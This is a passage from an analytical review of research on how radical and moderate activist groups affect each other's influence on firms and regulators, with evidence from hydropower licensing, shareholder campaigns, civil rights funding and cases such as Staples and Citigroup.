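A hydroelectric plant in the United States needs a 30- to 50-year licence from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The state must first certify that the plant meets its water-quality standards, so state officials can delay a project or add conditions. Grandy and Hiatt collected 778 applications from FERC's records. FERC had approved 88 per cent of them by the end of the period, so opponents could mainly affect the wait, which averaged 1,695 days.

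The study classed formal objections that activists filed during the public comment period as moderate, and protests that newspapers reported as radical. Each protest counted for three years against any application on the same waterway. About 12 per cent of applications faced objections and protests together at some point. Protesters usually also demanded more than objectors did. In 2016 some called on regulators to "breach the dams" that interfered with spawning salmon, while a typical objector asked FERC to protect the river's other uses. Unlike the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, the study therefore can't separate tactics from demands.

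Grandy and Hiatt expected the effect to depend on regulators' discretion, their freedom to interpret and apply the law. Laws in Kansas and Indiana stop state regulators from adding to the federal requirements, while California and New York add their own restrictions. To measure discretion in each state and year, they used an existing index of 20 kinds of property-rights law, weighted by severity. Such laws discourage agencies from limiting what owners do with their property, so regulators have less discretion in states with more of them.

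Their model treats the logarithm of the waiting time as a sum of terms for the objections, the protests, the plant's size, the state's wealth and politics, and other factors, plus an extra term if an application faced both tactics. In states with wide discretion, the extra term was 0.641, which multiplies the wait by *e*^0.641, or 1.90. The ranges in the table follow from the standard errors.

| Regulators' discretion | Yearly observations | Change in wait when both tactics are present | 95% range |
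|---|---|---|---|
| All states | 5,885 | 33% longer | 23% shorter to 130% longer |
| Wide | 4,735 | 90% longer | 25% to 189% longer |
| Narrow | 1,150 | 33% shorter | 4% to 53% shorter |

At the average wait, these effects add about 1,526 days where discretion was wide and subtract about 560 where it was narrow. Across all states, the effect is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so a study that ignored discretion would have missed both effects.

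Grandy and Hiatt attribute the difference to who gets blamed. Officials with wide discretion are held responsible for their decisions, so a protest threatens their agency's reputation. The agency typically can't grant all that protesters ask for, but it can agree to what objectors want, which may end the conflict. Objections alone don't pose the same threat, and in these states they had no significant effect on the wait.

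Officials with narrow discretion can say that they are only applying the law. Critics then have to turn to legislators, who have less to fear from a small group of voters and can portray the whole movement as extremist. In these states, objections alone slowed licensing, probably because the law required officials to consider them, and protest seems to have cancelled part of that effect. The 33 per cent figure is relative to what the two tactics would have done separately. An application that drew both may still have taken longer than one that drew neither, so the figure does not show that these firms benefited from opposition.

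The pattern also appeared when Grandy and Hiatt measured discretion by the number of state agencies involved in licensing, reasoning that officials who share a decision can blame each other. It held when they compared each state with itself over time. Those comparisons account for differences in how long states usually take, but not for differences in how their politicians react to protest. States with many property-rights laws may also have voters who dislike protesters, which could produce the same result regardless of how much discretion officials had. The controls for the governor's party and for the environmental voting record of the state's members of Congress reduce this concern but do not remove it.

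Two other features of the data limit the result. Both tactics were present in only 1.8 per cent of the yearly observations, or about 106. If these were spread evenly, the estimate for narrow discretion depends on about 20 of them. The study also measured how long licences took to issue, not their terms, so a delay doesn't show that objectors won a concession. An agency that satisfied them by requiring a fish ladder might issue the licence later or sooner.

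*Policy Influence*, a study of whether coalitions lobbying American agencies got the rules they wanted, found little evidence that public pressure campaigns made them more successful. Coalitions did better when they mobilised more members of Congress.

Grandy and Hiatt suggest that managers' discretion may matter too, since some are freer than others to respond to activists. They also expect radicals to help moderates more against firms that sell directly to consumers. Neither idea has been tested yet. In exploratory work, they found that hydropower companies suffered less from combined moderate and radical tactics if they had addressed the concerns of regulators and moderate groups early.

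### Oil companies under two kinds of pressure

In *Organizational Responses to Public and Private Politics*, Hiatt, Grandy and Lee (2015) studied decisions that American oil and gas companies made from 1982 to 2010. They compared climate activists' expert testimony at congressional hearings with their protests against particular companies. Congress passed no federal climate regulation that met the movement's demands in this period, so the hearings could influence companies only by making them fear future laws.

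In the study, hearings led companies to adopt new practices, while protests led them to work on their image by issuing press releases and joining associations that addressed climate concerns. Press releases and memberships usually cost less than changing how a company operates, so in the bargaining model's terms, the protests won small offers.

Hiatt and colleagues drew on research on radical flanks to predict that protests would make firms more responsive to hearings. They found instead that firms under more pressure from protests were less likely to respond to hearings, and vice versa. This may be because a company that has answered its critics in one way feels less need to answer them in another.

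In their 2023 article, however, Grandy and Hiatt cite this study as an example of a positive radical flank effect, saying that firms facing both tactics were less likely to concede to radicals and more likely to respond to moderates. The original summary of results supports only the claim about radicals. Based on that summary, the study is evidence that the two tactics weakened each other and shouldn't be counted as a success for radical flanks.

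### How protest affects the search for a partner

Targeting can also change a firm over a longer period. *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics* (McDonnell, King and Soule, 2015) examines how firms become more receptive to activists. Challenged firms adopt "social management devices", such as board committees on social responsibility, which also affect how the firms respond later. If so, a moderate group may benefit from a protest years before it arrived, and a study limited to same-year effects will miss this.

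Their measure of receptivity is based on how a company responds to shareholder proposals on social issues. The company can concede enough for the proposer to withdraw, let shareholders vote, or ask the securities regulator for permission to exclude the proposal. The score runs from −1 for a company that fights every proposal to 1 for one that always concedes. Its advantage is that it records how a company treats a demand whether or not anybody protests outside.

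A partnership also needs a willing group. In *Frenemies*, Odziemkowska (2022) studied 25 years of dealings between environmental groups and large American firms. The data cover 500 firms and 136 groups, with more than 1,800 clashes and 357 partnerships, according to *Friend or foe?*, an account from her university's Rotman Insights Hub. *The Allies Of Others* (Odziemkowska, 2019), an earlier version, used 300 firms and 118 groups.

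In the earlier version, activists had previously targeted more than 85 per cent of the 63 firms that had formed partnerships. This is consistent with the idea that confrontation leads firms to partner with moderate groups, but large, well-known firms attract both protesters and partners, so the two could go together even if neither caused the other.

To separate them, Odziemkowska used an instrument, a variable that changes how often activists target a firm but should not otherwise affect whether the firm finds a partner. Her instrument was the number of legal cases the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had brought against the firm. In this analysis, extra targeting made a partnership less likely on average.

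She attributes this to groups' fear of how other activists will react. A targeted firm wants a partner to repair its reputation, but a group that agrees may look like a traitor. This risk should be greatest in movements with few cooperative ties between radicals, who want to replace existing systems, and moderates, who want to reform them. About 1.5 extra challenges against a previously untargeted firm raised the chance of a partnership by 23 per cent in movements with many such ties and by 2 per cent in movements with few.

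Other evidence supports this. Odziemkowska found 72 cases of one environmental group criticising another, and they were more common in divided movements. Division also deterred financially weak groups more than groups that could withstand losing some support. In the mid-1990s, the North American Free Trade Agreement split the environmental movement, and no group in her data formed a partnership with a firm that activists had targeted in the previous year. After the split ended, nearly 40 per cent of the firms that formed partnerships had been targeted in the previous year. However, few partnerships of any kind began during the split, so this comparison is only suggestive.

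The instrument is the weak point because an EPA accusation of lawbreaking may itself lead environmental groups to avoid a company, even if nobody protests. Odziemkowska found that firms with partners did not receive lower penalties or faster resolutions in EPA cases. This makes it less likely that firms seek partners to influence the agency, but it doesn't rule out that the cases themselves deter groups.

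If her explanation is right, the bargaining model leaves out an important effect of threats on cooperative groups. In the model, a stronger threat makes firms offer more, and the cooperative group takes the best offer. In her data, a stronger threat makes firms keener to find a partner but also makes groups more reluctant to become one. Radicals then help moderates most when the two groups already get on well enough for the moderates to risk a deal. The firm's receptivity also mattered. Among firms challenged six times in a year, those in the top tenth for receptivity were 1.7 times as likely to form a partnership as those in the bottom tenth.

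Odziemkowska also searched the tax filings of groups that had worked with firms for signs that they paid for other groups' campaigns, as they should under the bargaining model. She found no such support, in cash or in kind, from 2001 onwards. The filings name only recipients of more than $5,000, so smaller contributions would not appear. The strategy+business article *Sorting through Corporate Protest Tactics* reports that different types of activist almost never coordinate, although they are well aware of each other's role in pressuring companies.

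Partnerships that follow protest may also achieve less. In *How Social Movements Catalyze Firm Innovation*, Odziemkowska and Zhu (2025) found that confrontation was associated with more innovation close to a firm's existing expertise, and collaboration with innovation that drew on more distant knowledge. Both effects were smaller when collaboration came after confrontation. Odziemkowska and Zhu suggest that firms in this position may want a partner's reputation more than its knowledge. Counting partnerships would therefore overstate what confrontation had achieved.

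### Whether a partner keeps other groups away

The shield matters to the bargaining model because firms give something in return for it. An earlier study by McDonnell, cited by Odziemkowska, found that activists targeted firms 56 per cent less often in the year after the firms co-sponsored an activist campaign. In 2004, for example, Nordstrom and H&M joined PETA's boycott over shearing practices in the Australian wool industry, according to strategy+business. But joining a campaign against someone else's conduct is different from a firm accepting an adviser on its own conduct.

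In a chapter of Odziemkowska's dissertation, she and McDonnell compared challenges to firms before and after ordinary partnerships, using data on 110 environmental groups and 179 firms from 2002 to 2012. They counted only challenges from groups that were not the firm's partners. The simple average fell modestly, from 0.96 challenges in the four years before a partnership to 0.81 afterwards, and some firms saw no improvement.

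Which partner a firm had made more difference. Firms whose partner had challenged a company in the previous year faced 0.62 challenges on average, compared with 1.38 for firms with a more peaceful partner. The effect remained when the researchers compared each firm with itself over time. A partner's standing with politicians, measured by its invitations to testify before Congress, made no significant difference. A firm that wants protection would therefore do better with a partner that other activists trust, even if it is less respectable.

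Having a combative partner reduced later challenges to a firm when the partnership focused on work outside the firm, such as public education, but not significantly when it aimed to change the firm's own operations. This protection therefore doesn't seem to come from an expectation that the firm will improve. Companies could gain this part of the protection without conceding much, and the movement would get little in return for challenging them less, unless the outside work is valuable in itself.

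Shared directors also appeared to protect firms. For a group that had challenged a firm once, the model predicted 0.2 fewer challenges to that firm the next year if the group shared a director with the firm's partner. This applied only to partnerships between one firm and one group, where the partner has more reason to speak up for the company.

The dissertation's evidence for this effect is thinner than its statistical significance suggests. Only about 135 of some 132,000 yearly pairings of a firm and a group had such a link. At the average rate of roughly four challenges per thousand pairings, about half a challenge would be expected among them. The estimates imply that there were none, which could easily have happened without the effect.

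The published version by Odziemkowska and McDonnell is better evidence because it covers more firms and groups and corrects for how they choose each other. Its results for well-connected and combative partners are in the same direction, and criticism from others, including the media, also declined.

### Public debate and backlash

Radicals may also help moderates by changing what people argue about, before any firm or regulator has to decide. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman looked for this effect in a 2019 article on Bill McKibben, the American environmentalist who called on investors to sell their shares in fossil-fuel companies. They used text-analysis software to study news articles on climate change from 2011 to 2015. As the divestment campaign became more common in the coverage, previously marginal ideas, such as a carbon tax, got more attention.

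This is evidence of a radical flank effect on discourse. McKibben's demand was radical, but his methods were fairly conventional, so the result differs from the experiments in which radical demands alone did little to help moderates. However, many things affect news coverage at once, and coverage of a carbon tax can continue for years without any oil company changing its plans.

The evidence for backlash comes closer to measuring concessions, although most of it is older and not statistical. Grandy and Hiatt cite two cases. Munro's 2005 study of British animal-rights activism found that activists became drastically less effective, and Wall's 1999 work on Earth First found that the group's damaged reputation hindered both policy reform and changes in corporate practice. In the United States, politicians used arson attacks on abortion clinics to discredit all opponents of abortion, including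 moderate organisations.

These cases deserve more weight than their small number suggests, because they involve tactics that the statistical studies hardly cover. The hydropower study counts any reported protest as radical, so its finding that protests and objections work well together under some regulators is no reassurance to a moderate group whose allies commit arson. The results for narrow discretion also agree with the case studies, and suggest that backlash is most likely where decision-makers can dismiss the whole movement with few consequences.

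### Separating cause from coincidence

If radicals choose difficult targets, their protests will look less effective than they are. Suppose that 100 easy firms would each have a 50 per cent chance of conceding to a moderate group, and 100 difficult firms a 10 per cent chance. A protest raises either chance by 10 percentage points. Radicals protest against 20 easy firms and 80 difficult ones. On average, 28 per cent of the firms that face protests concede, compared with 42 per cent of the rest. Protest appears to reduce concessions by 14 points, although it makes each targeted firm more likely to concede. If radicals choose easy targets instead, as several studies of activists have found, their protests will look more effective than they are.

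Comparing each firm with itself over time controls for how difficult the firm is to move, as long as that doesn't change. It doesn't control for moderates arriving because a deal is near. A company may privately decide to change, invite a cooperative group to advise it, and face a last protest from campaigners who want to hurry it along. Both kinds of group would then appear in the data as active just before the concession, even if neither had caused it.

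An instrument can deal with this if it affects the firm's decision only through the activists. Besides the EPA cases, Odziemkowska used extreme weather near a company's headquarters, reasoning that executives who experience a disaster become more receptive to environmental demands. Weather is a more convincing instrument than a prosecution because it doesn't result from the company's own conduct, but it can still disrupt a firm in ways unrelated to its managers' opinions.

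The hydropower study has a different advantage because objectors must file during a public comment period, so they can't wait until approval or refusal looks certain. Protesters can come at any time, however, and an application that is slow for other reasons gives them more years to appear. Some of the link between protest and delay may therefore exist because delay leads to protest. This can't easily explain why combined tactics were associated with shorter waits where regulators had little discretion.

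Private talks are harder to account for because no statistical method can recover a meeting that nobody recorded. According to strategy+business, groups that negotiate often avoid press coverage because it can sour the talks. Odziemkowska's team read about 34,720 items for the study of the shield, adding press releases to newspaper reports partly because newspapers favour stories about conflict. The team would still have missed any agreement that neither side announced, and would have credited any resulting change to whoever was protesting at the time. Official records are a better source where they exist. The formal objections in FERC's records received no media coverage outside government publications, so a study that relied on newspapers would have missed the moderates.

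Failed campaigns tend to go unrecorded because activists publicise their victories and journalists lose interest in stalemates. Researchers can address this by starting from a list of possible targets instead of a list of known campaigns. Grandy and Hiatt began with every licence application, including those that nobody opposed, and Odziemkowska drew her 300 firms at random from companies that had appeared in the Fortune 500. However, she took her list of groups from newspaper descriptions of environmental activists, so groups too obscure for the press are missing. Neither approach can identify firms that changed their practices early because they feared a campaign, since there was no protest to record.

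## Field evidence on competition for money and credit

The best-known figures on how radicals affect moderates' income come from the American civil rights movement. They have large gaps, even though donations leave better records than private talks. Haines's 1984 article on radical flank effects covered the movement's funding from 1957 to 1970, and his 1988 book, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream*, went back to 1952.

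### Who paid for the civil rights movement

Haines measured income from outside supporters, including individuals, churches, trade unions, foundations, companies and government. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) lists the seven organisations he ranked from moderate to radical: the National Urban League, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the Southern Regional Council, Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC).

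At first, SNCC and the NAACP differed mainly in tactics. According to NCRP's *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (2023), SNCC's students and recent graduates led most of the local sit-ins and voter registration drives, while the NAACP concentrated on lawsuits and rarely called on its mass membership to protest.

The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the whole movement's income rose sharply in the 1960s. After 1965 the income of SNCC and CORE fell. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped the moderates financially. Much of the money must have been new, because the total would not have grown if donors had merely switched from one kind of group to the other.

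The dates don't fit this explanation perfectly. The moderates' income began to rise three years before SNCC existed, so SNCC can at most have sped up the increase. Haines also counted four major laws of 1964 and 1965, including the Voting Rights Act, as gains that radicals helped moderates win, because the laws met old demands of the NAACP and the Urban League during a racial crisis. But the Black Panthers, one of the groups he considered threatening enough to make moderates more acceptable, formed in 1966, after these laws passed.

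The income figures are also incomplete. Morgan points out that 46 per cent of them are estimated or missing, and that the seven groups do not include the Black Panthers or the Black Muslims. Estimates that assume steady growth cannot show whether donations jumped after a particular protest or riot.

Moderates may also have gained for reasons unrelated to radicals. The Ford Foundation increased the share of its domestic spending that went to grants relating to African Americans from 2.5 per cent in 1965 to 40 per cent in 1970. The Rockefeller Archive Center notes that Ford had new leadership at the time and that its staff were pressing for more support for racial justice. Ford's leaders may have been responding to unrest, but no one can tell from these figures how much of the increase was due to that.

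It is also unclear which radicals would deserve the credit. In Chenoweth and Schock's (2017) summary of the argument, both the militant ideology of Black Power and the urban riots increased funding for moderates. But riots are not a campaign by an organised group, so a foundation that gave to the Urban League because it feared another riot might have done the same if SNCC had never existed.

The radicals also lost money for reasons of their own. In JTA's *Militant Negro Groups Lose Jewish Support; Charged with Anti-Semitism*, a news report from the period, a CORE official said that contributions fell significantly after a chapter member made an antisemitic remark in public. The report also lists King's SCLC among the groups whose income from northern liberals had declined. The SCLC was committed to nonviolence, so donors were not simply moving their money to groups with milder tactics.

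### Donors who fund both kinds of group

By June 1963 Stephen Currier, president of the Taconic Foundation, had proposed a council that would collect contributions and divide them among the leading civil rights organisations to avoid squabbles over funds, according to Kirk's *Montgomery Bus Boycott, 1955–1956*. That year Currier also organised a New York fundraiser that brought in $800,000, according to Inside Philanthropy, which describes him and his wife Audrey as important funders of SNCC.

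This is direct evidence of a donor trying to coordinate groups that used different tactics. *Freedom Funders* (Dobson, 2014) describes how four foundations, including Taconic, supported the movement's leading organisations between 1955 and 1965. The council resembles the joint appeals that charities run for humanitarian emergencies.

A shared donor may also make the confrontational groups less threatening. In November 1963 Malcolm X accused Currier of paying to make that summer's March on Washington less confrontational. Abrahamson (2016) writes in *Philanthropy and Social Movements* that Malcolm X got several key facts wrong, but that many scholars share his view that elite donors' money weakens radical movements. Taconic commissioned Abrahamson's research, though he kept control over its conclusions. If the accusation is right about some donors, their money could leave cooperative groups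 worse off under the bargaining model, because a milder campaign threatens less harm and so wins smaller offers.

There is much less evidence of coordination by donors in campaigns against companies. The Tides Foundation gave grants to both RAN and the EDF in 2013, which shows that the two groups shared a funder but not that anyone planned the combination. If Tides was passing on money from separate donors, the grants might not reflect one donor's preferences.

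Better evidence would be a grant agreement that mentioned the other group's work, or signs that foundations tended to increase their support for confrontational groups shortly before a cooperative group began talks with the same company. Comparing many foundations could also show whether they fund such pairs more often than expected from the groups' size and fame. Odziemkowska searched tax filings and found no sign that cooperative groups paid for other groups' campaigns, but this does not rule out the possibility, because a donor can support both groups without any money passing between them.

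### Specialisation and survival

Groups that compete for the same supporters may try to stand out by specialising. King and Soule (2008), in *Competition and Resource Partitioning in Three Social Movement Industries*, tested this on peace, women's and environmental organisations. According to a summary by AcaWiki, they used *New York Times* reports of protests from 1960 to 1986 and limited the sample to groups active in New York State. They measured how narrow each group's goals and range of tactics were.

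They found that competition led groups to specialise in both respects, but that specialised groups were less likely to survive. But specialists did better in movements dominated by a few large organisations. This fits resource partitioning theory, which sociologists developed to explain how small firms survive beside large ones. When a few big brewers all make beer for the average drinker, they leave room for microbreweries that serve people with unusual tastes. Similarly, when a few broad organisations dominate the environmental movement, some supporters may look for a group that does only one thing.

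According to AcaWiki, the measure of dominance was a Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each organisation's share of activity. The index is 0.10 for a movement of ten equal groups, and 0.52 for a movement in which one group has 70 per cent of the activity and three others have 10 per cent each. A new group with a narrow focus should have better prospects in the second movement, even though it would face a much larger rival there.

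Competition leads groups to specialise even though specialising appears dangerous, and there are at least two possible explanations. A small group facing many rivals may be in danger whether or not it specialises, and may do so because it has no better option. Alternatively, a narrow focus may attract supporters quickly but leave the group with nothing to do when its issue is settled or goes out of fashion. Both would produce the pattern that King and Soule found, but specialisation itself would shorten the group's life only in the second case.

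These results bear only indirectly on the division between cooperative and confrontational groups. The data include an organisation only if the newspaper reported it taking part in a protest, so a group that only advised companies would be missing. The "specialists" are protest groups with a narrow range of tactics, and the study can't show whether a purely cooperative group survives longer than one that both advises and protests.

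### Campaigns for attention and campaigns for votes

*NGO Activism*, first posted in 2024 and revised in January 2026, provides more recent data on what groups gain from different kinds of campaign. Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith studied 2,512 hostile campaigns by 731 groups against 523 American firms between 2010 and 2021. They looked at when each campaign began relative to the firm's annual general meeting, where shareholders vote on proposals about matters such as emissions or working conditions.

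The shareholder meeting attracts reporters, but by then it is usually too late to change the result. For example, investors had submitted more than 85 per cent of the eligible votes before Microsoft's 2023 meeting began. A group that wants publicity should therefore campaign on the day of the meeting, and one that wants to influence the vote should start earlier. Campaigns are five to six times more common in the week of the meeting than in other weeks, but the average group ran only 0.24 of its 3.2 campaigns, or about 8 per cent, on the date of the meeting. The paper's text gives 24 per cent, which appears to be the average number, 0.24, misread as a percentage.

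Fioretti and colleagues compared groups' first three campaigns with their later ones, and groups founded after 2000 with older ones. They counted a proposal as successful if it passed or if the shareholder withdrew it before the meeting, since a withdrawal usually means the firm had agreed to do something.

| Outcome | Campaign on the day of the meeting | Campaign in the months before |
|---|---|---|
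| Negative news about the firm | Clear extra rise for a group's first three campaigns, none for later ones | Smaller rise for new groups |
| Donations to the group | Rise for groups founded after 2000 | No comparable rise |
| Related proposal at the next year's meeting | About 2 points more likely after an experienced group's campaign | No comparable rise |
| Success of related proposals that year | No clear effect | 2 to 3 points higher |
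| Votes for related proposals that year | No clear effect | Almost 2 points higher, from an average of 24 per cent |
| Firm's environmental and social score a year later | No clear effect | About 2 per cent higher after an experienced group's campaign |
| Firm's sales | No change | No change |

In the bargaining model, a campaign works by threatening the firm with harm. Judging by the last row, firms seem to have lost few customers to these campaigns, so if they feared them, it was more likely because of pressure from investors or damage to their reputation.

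The gains before the meeting are small and uneven. Proposals succeeded more often when a campaign began six months or one month before the vote, but not clearly in the months between. Fioretti and colleagues suggest that the earlier campaigns lead to settlements and the later ones to votes. That is reasonable, but the pattern could also be due to chance, because they estimated a separate effect for each of seven months. If timing made no difference and the estimates were independent, there would still be about a 30 per cent chance that at least one would be significant by the usual test.

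Groups might also choose their dates according to how likely a firm is to give in. To address this, the researchers used the Fashion Transparency Index, an annual ranking of clothing brands. Between 2016 and 2019 its publisher released it around 24 April, the anniversary of the Rana Plaza factory collapse in Bangladesh, regardless of when companies held their meetings. Related proposals were 7 percentage points more likely to succeed if the index came out before the meeting. This method separates timing from choice well, but there were only 40 proposals. If half came before publication and half after, a 7-point gap would amount to one or two proposals.

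The latest version of the paper adds a test of how campaigns work. Campaigns were most effective at firms with moderately concentrated ownership. Fioretti and colleagues take this as a sign that activists help shareholders act together, since a dominant owner needs no help and thousands of tiny ones are too hard to organise. They would expect ownership to matter less if campaigns mainly gave investors new information.

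### Awareness, credibility and age

In the model proposed to explain these results, a group builds up awareness and credibility. Awareness is how familiar shareholders are with the issue, and credibility is how likely they think it is that the group can keep up the pressure. Awareness fades unless the group renews it. If half of it lasts from one year to the next, a group that starts from nothing and campaigns at every annual meeting reaches 50 per cent of maximum awareness after one year, 75 after two and 88 after three. A fourth campaign adds little, which would explain why experienced groups gained no extra news coverage.

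Whether a group should campaign before a shareholder meeting or wait for the day itself depends on how credible shareholders think it is. Suppose publicity on the day is worth 10 to the group, publicity beforehand is worth 4, and influencing the vote would be worth another 15 if the group is credible. If shareholders think there is a 20 per cent chance that it is, an early campaign is worth 4 + 0.2 × 15 = 7, so the group does better to wait. At 60 per cent, an early campaign is worth 13. The group should switch to campaigning early at 40 per cent, or at a lower figure if it also cares about its future reputation, because a successful early campaign raises its credibility, although a failed one lowers it.

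Groups do seem to switch. Their first campaigns tend to fall close to the meeting, and later ones progressively earlier. The groups that people search for most on Google campaign several months ahead. The main estimate compares campaigns by the same group within a single year, which is a short time to observe a life cycle, but the pattern is similar across years.

A proposal was more likely to succeed if the group campaigning on the same cause had run more campaigns on meeting days in the past, but the group's past campaigns at other times made no detectable difference. This fits the model less well than the other results do. In the model, early campaigns are the ones that reveal whether a group is credible, so they should have helped at least as much as campaigns on meeting days. This suggests that being well known matters more to a group's later influence than a record of early campaigns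 does.

The study includes only hostile campaigns and so leaves out groups that work purely as advisers. Even a group that campaigns in February is confrontational, so this is not a division of labour between cooperative and confrontational groups. An early campaign that ends with a withdrawn proposal resembles an engagement, because the firm gives something to avoid a public vote. Groups may therefore come closer to negotiating as they gain experience, without giving up the threat of a vote. But more than half of the groups ran only one campaign in the period, so most did not stay in the data long enough to change roles.

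New and established groups could divide the labour only if the publicity won by new groups helped established ones. That could happen, since shareholders who learn about an issue from a newcomer's protest may support another group's proposal a year later. But Fioretti and colleagues model only one activist group and leave open whether several groups targeting the same firm strengthen or weaken each other's influence.

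### How donors and evaluators assign credit

The study's donation data come closest to showing what donors reward. Younger groups received more money when they campaigned on the day of the meeting, although such campaigns had little effect on that year's votes. Campaigns that did affect votes brought no comparable increase to any group. This supports the concern, based on models of donation contests, that donors give money in response to activity they can see.

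This evidence is far from proof. Only 115 American groups had usable tax records, and the records give donations by year, so other events in the same year may have affected the totals. These groups were also much richer than a typical protest group, with average assets of $50 million. An increase in one group's donations may have come from new donors or at the expense of its rivals.

Direct evidence about rival claims to credit is even scarcer. In Jackson, Mississippi, the NAACP and SNCC disagreed over who deserved credit for a brief period of nonviolent action after the Freedom Rides, the bus journeys that challenged segregation, but that dispute was about a protest rather than a concession. Most public evidence about corporate pledges comes from groups' own accounts, such as Greenpeace's report on its campaign against Asia Pulp & Paper, and each group has an interest in emphasising its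 own part. There seems to be no systematic comparison of what different groups said about the same pledge, or of the rules coalitions use to decide who may announce a win.

Organisations that advise donors, such as Animal Charity Evaluators, have to decide how to divide credit when several charities have pressed the same company. Suppose one group spends $100,000 negotiating with an egg producer and another spends $300,000 protesting against it. The producer agrees to improve conditions for a million hens, but would have refused either group on its own.

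| Way of dividing the credit | Hens per dollar, negotiators | Hens per dollar, protesters |
|---|---|---|
| Each gets full credit, because the pledge would have failed without it | 10 | 3.3 |
| Equal shares | 5 | 1.7 |
| Shares in proportion to spending | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The first method counts every hen twice. The second makes the negotiators look three times as efficient only because talking costs less than protesting. The third avoids double counting and assesses the campaign as a whole fairly, but it always rates the two groups equally, so a donor can't use it to decide which to fund. For that, the donor needs to know what each group would achieve with more money, and a past pledge is weak evidence of this, however the evaluator divides the credit.

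## Case histories of cooperative and confrontational campaigns against companies

Case histories can show who threatened a company, who negotiated with it, and whether it kept its promises, which statistics and tax records usually don't show. Scholars most often cite cases from the paper, banking, fast food and timber industries.

### Staples and its paper suppliers

Baron and colleagues write that Staples worked with Greenpeace while the Rainforest Action Network protested, whereas Grandy and Hiatt write that Staples worked with the Environmental Defense Fund. The two accounts must describe different events, because the Greenpeace episode dates from 2014 and Grandy and Hiatt rely partly on a 2008 work by Barnett and Hoffman.

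The first large campaign against Staples began around November 2000, when 97 per cent of its copy paper came from virgin wood, according to the GrassRoots Recycling Network (2001). Two regional groups, Dogwood Alliance and ForestEthics, led the campaign. Their coalition included RAN and local Earth First groups (LA Indymedia, *Activists Convince Staples to go Old-Growth Free*, 2002). Over two years, the campaign held more than 600 protests at Staples stores and generated tens of thousands of letters and calls to the chief executive, according to American Whitewater's *Dogwood Alliance Scores Protection for Southern Forests* (2002).

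Staples first made small changes, introducing two lines of partly recycled paper and co-sponsoring a national recycling day, which the campaigners dismissed as greenwashing. In November 2002 it promised to triple the recycled content of its paper and to phase out products from endangered forests. Staples (2002) said it had developed the policy with environmental groups, "including Forest Ethics and Dogwood Alliance", which had led the protests.

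Staples' announcement does not mention the EDF. The EDF may have been among the groups it left out, or may have advised the company at some other time before 2008, but no announcement from the period seems to confirm either. In 2009 Hoffman, who co-wrote the 2008 work, described a very similar division of labour at an office-supply company, but as a hypothetical example involving two other groups. Without better evidence, the EDF episode shouldn't count as a case of radicals helping moderates.

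Trillium Asset Management's *Nailing Down Staples' Forest Commitments* reviewed the promises three years later. Trillium, an investment firm that had pressed Staples to act, found that average recycled content had risen from about 9 per cent to 28.5, just short of the 30 per cent target. Progress on endangered forests was slower. ForestEthics said Staples still needed a system to identify every product that came from those forests. A company can measure recycled content fairly easily, but to avoid endangered forests it has to trace its wood through many suppliers.

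In early 2008 Staples stopped buying from Asia Pulp & Paper (APP), which had supplied about 9 per cent of its own-brand paper. Staples called APP a "great peril to our brand" (Butler 2008, *Staples dumps Asia Pulp & Paper over its destruction of virgin rainforests*). A Staples vice president said engagement with APP was no longer possible, so Staples had apparently tried to influence APP before dropping it.

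Activists then targeted APP's other customers. *Green Visigoths*, a hostile account in the business magazine Chief Executive, reports that RAN confronted fashion brands, including Gucci and H&M, over shopping bags from a company part-owned by APP. Greenpeace ran its own campaign for more than a year before APP's shareholders met Greenpeace's executives in early 2012, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Asia Pulp & Paper and Greenpeace*. APP made its forest pledge a year later, which opened the way for Staples to return in 2014.

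Greenpeace continued to put pressure on companies after it began working with APP. Greenpeace (2014) reported in July 2014 that Staples had stopped stocking paper from APRIL, another Indonesian producer, after Greenpeace found links between the two companies in China. In March 2015 Greenpeace suspended its work with APP because security guards at one of APP's suppliers had allegedly killed a farmer, Indra Pelani. It resumed in May, satisfied with APP's response, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Greenpeace resumes collaboration with APP after company commits to responsible operations* (2015).

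### Citigroup and the Equator Principles

RAN had plenty of experience with this kind of campaign before it targeted a bank. According to *Rainforest Radicals* (Benac, 2026), it never had more than about 25 staff under its founder, Randy Hayes, and relied on as many as 250 semi-independent local groups. During one week in October 1998, these groups protested at 70 or more Home Depot stores. An employee had given RAN the codes for the stores' loudspeakers, so activists could invite shoppers to see the rainforest mahogany in aisle seven. Home Depot eventually agreed to stop selling wood from rainforests and old-growth forests, and its competitor Lowe's called RAN the next day to make a deal.

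RAN usually did its own negotiating. When it organised a boycott of three Mitsubishi companies, the companies ignored most of their advisers and opened talks with RAN's leaders, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review. The resulting agreement helped spread sustainable forestry practices to some 400 companies. Hayes, who did not expect to defeat such opponents outright, aimed to make them uncomfortable enough to accept a settlement that was "at least a bold step in the right direction".

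Citigroup and three other banks responded to RAN's campaign over project finance with the Equator Principles, which they launched with several more banks in June 2003. A bank that refuses to finance a destructive dam when others don't may lose the business to a competitor, so it has a reason to want a common standard even without a campaign. But banks that write their own standard are likely to require only what most of them can accept.

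RAN continued its campaign against Citigroup after the principles were introduced, and settled only in January 2004, after the bank had agreed to a broader environmental policy. An industry standard may give a firm little protection from a group that has not accepted it. Although 80 banks eventually adopted the principles, that figure does not show how many harmful projects they refused to finance, which is what RAN had wanted to change.

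### McDonald's and PETA

McDonald's began working with the EDF on waste in 1990, long before its truce with People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), and replaced its polystyrene burger boxes with paper wraps. The two had carried out 48 environmental projects by 2016, according to Baron and colleagues. This cooperation did not protect McDonald's from criticism over animals, so the company needed a separate understanding with PETA.

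The nine-year truce ended in 2009 in a dispute over how chickens were killed. PETA wanted suppliers to use gas, and thought McDonald's was lagging behind Burger King and Wendy's. Burger King and Hardee's agreed, under PETA's guidance, to favour suppliers that used gas.

The truce seems to have depended both on McDonald's own promises and on how it compared with its rivals. Each concession by a competitor set a new minimum for the others, so PETA could raise its demands over time and no concession by McDonald's would settle the matter permanently.

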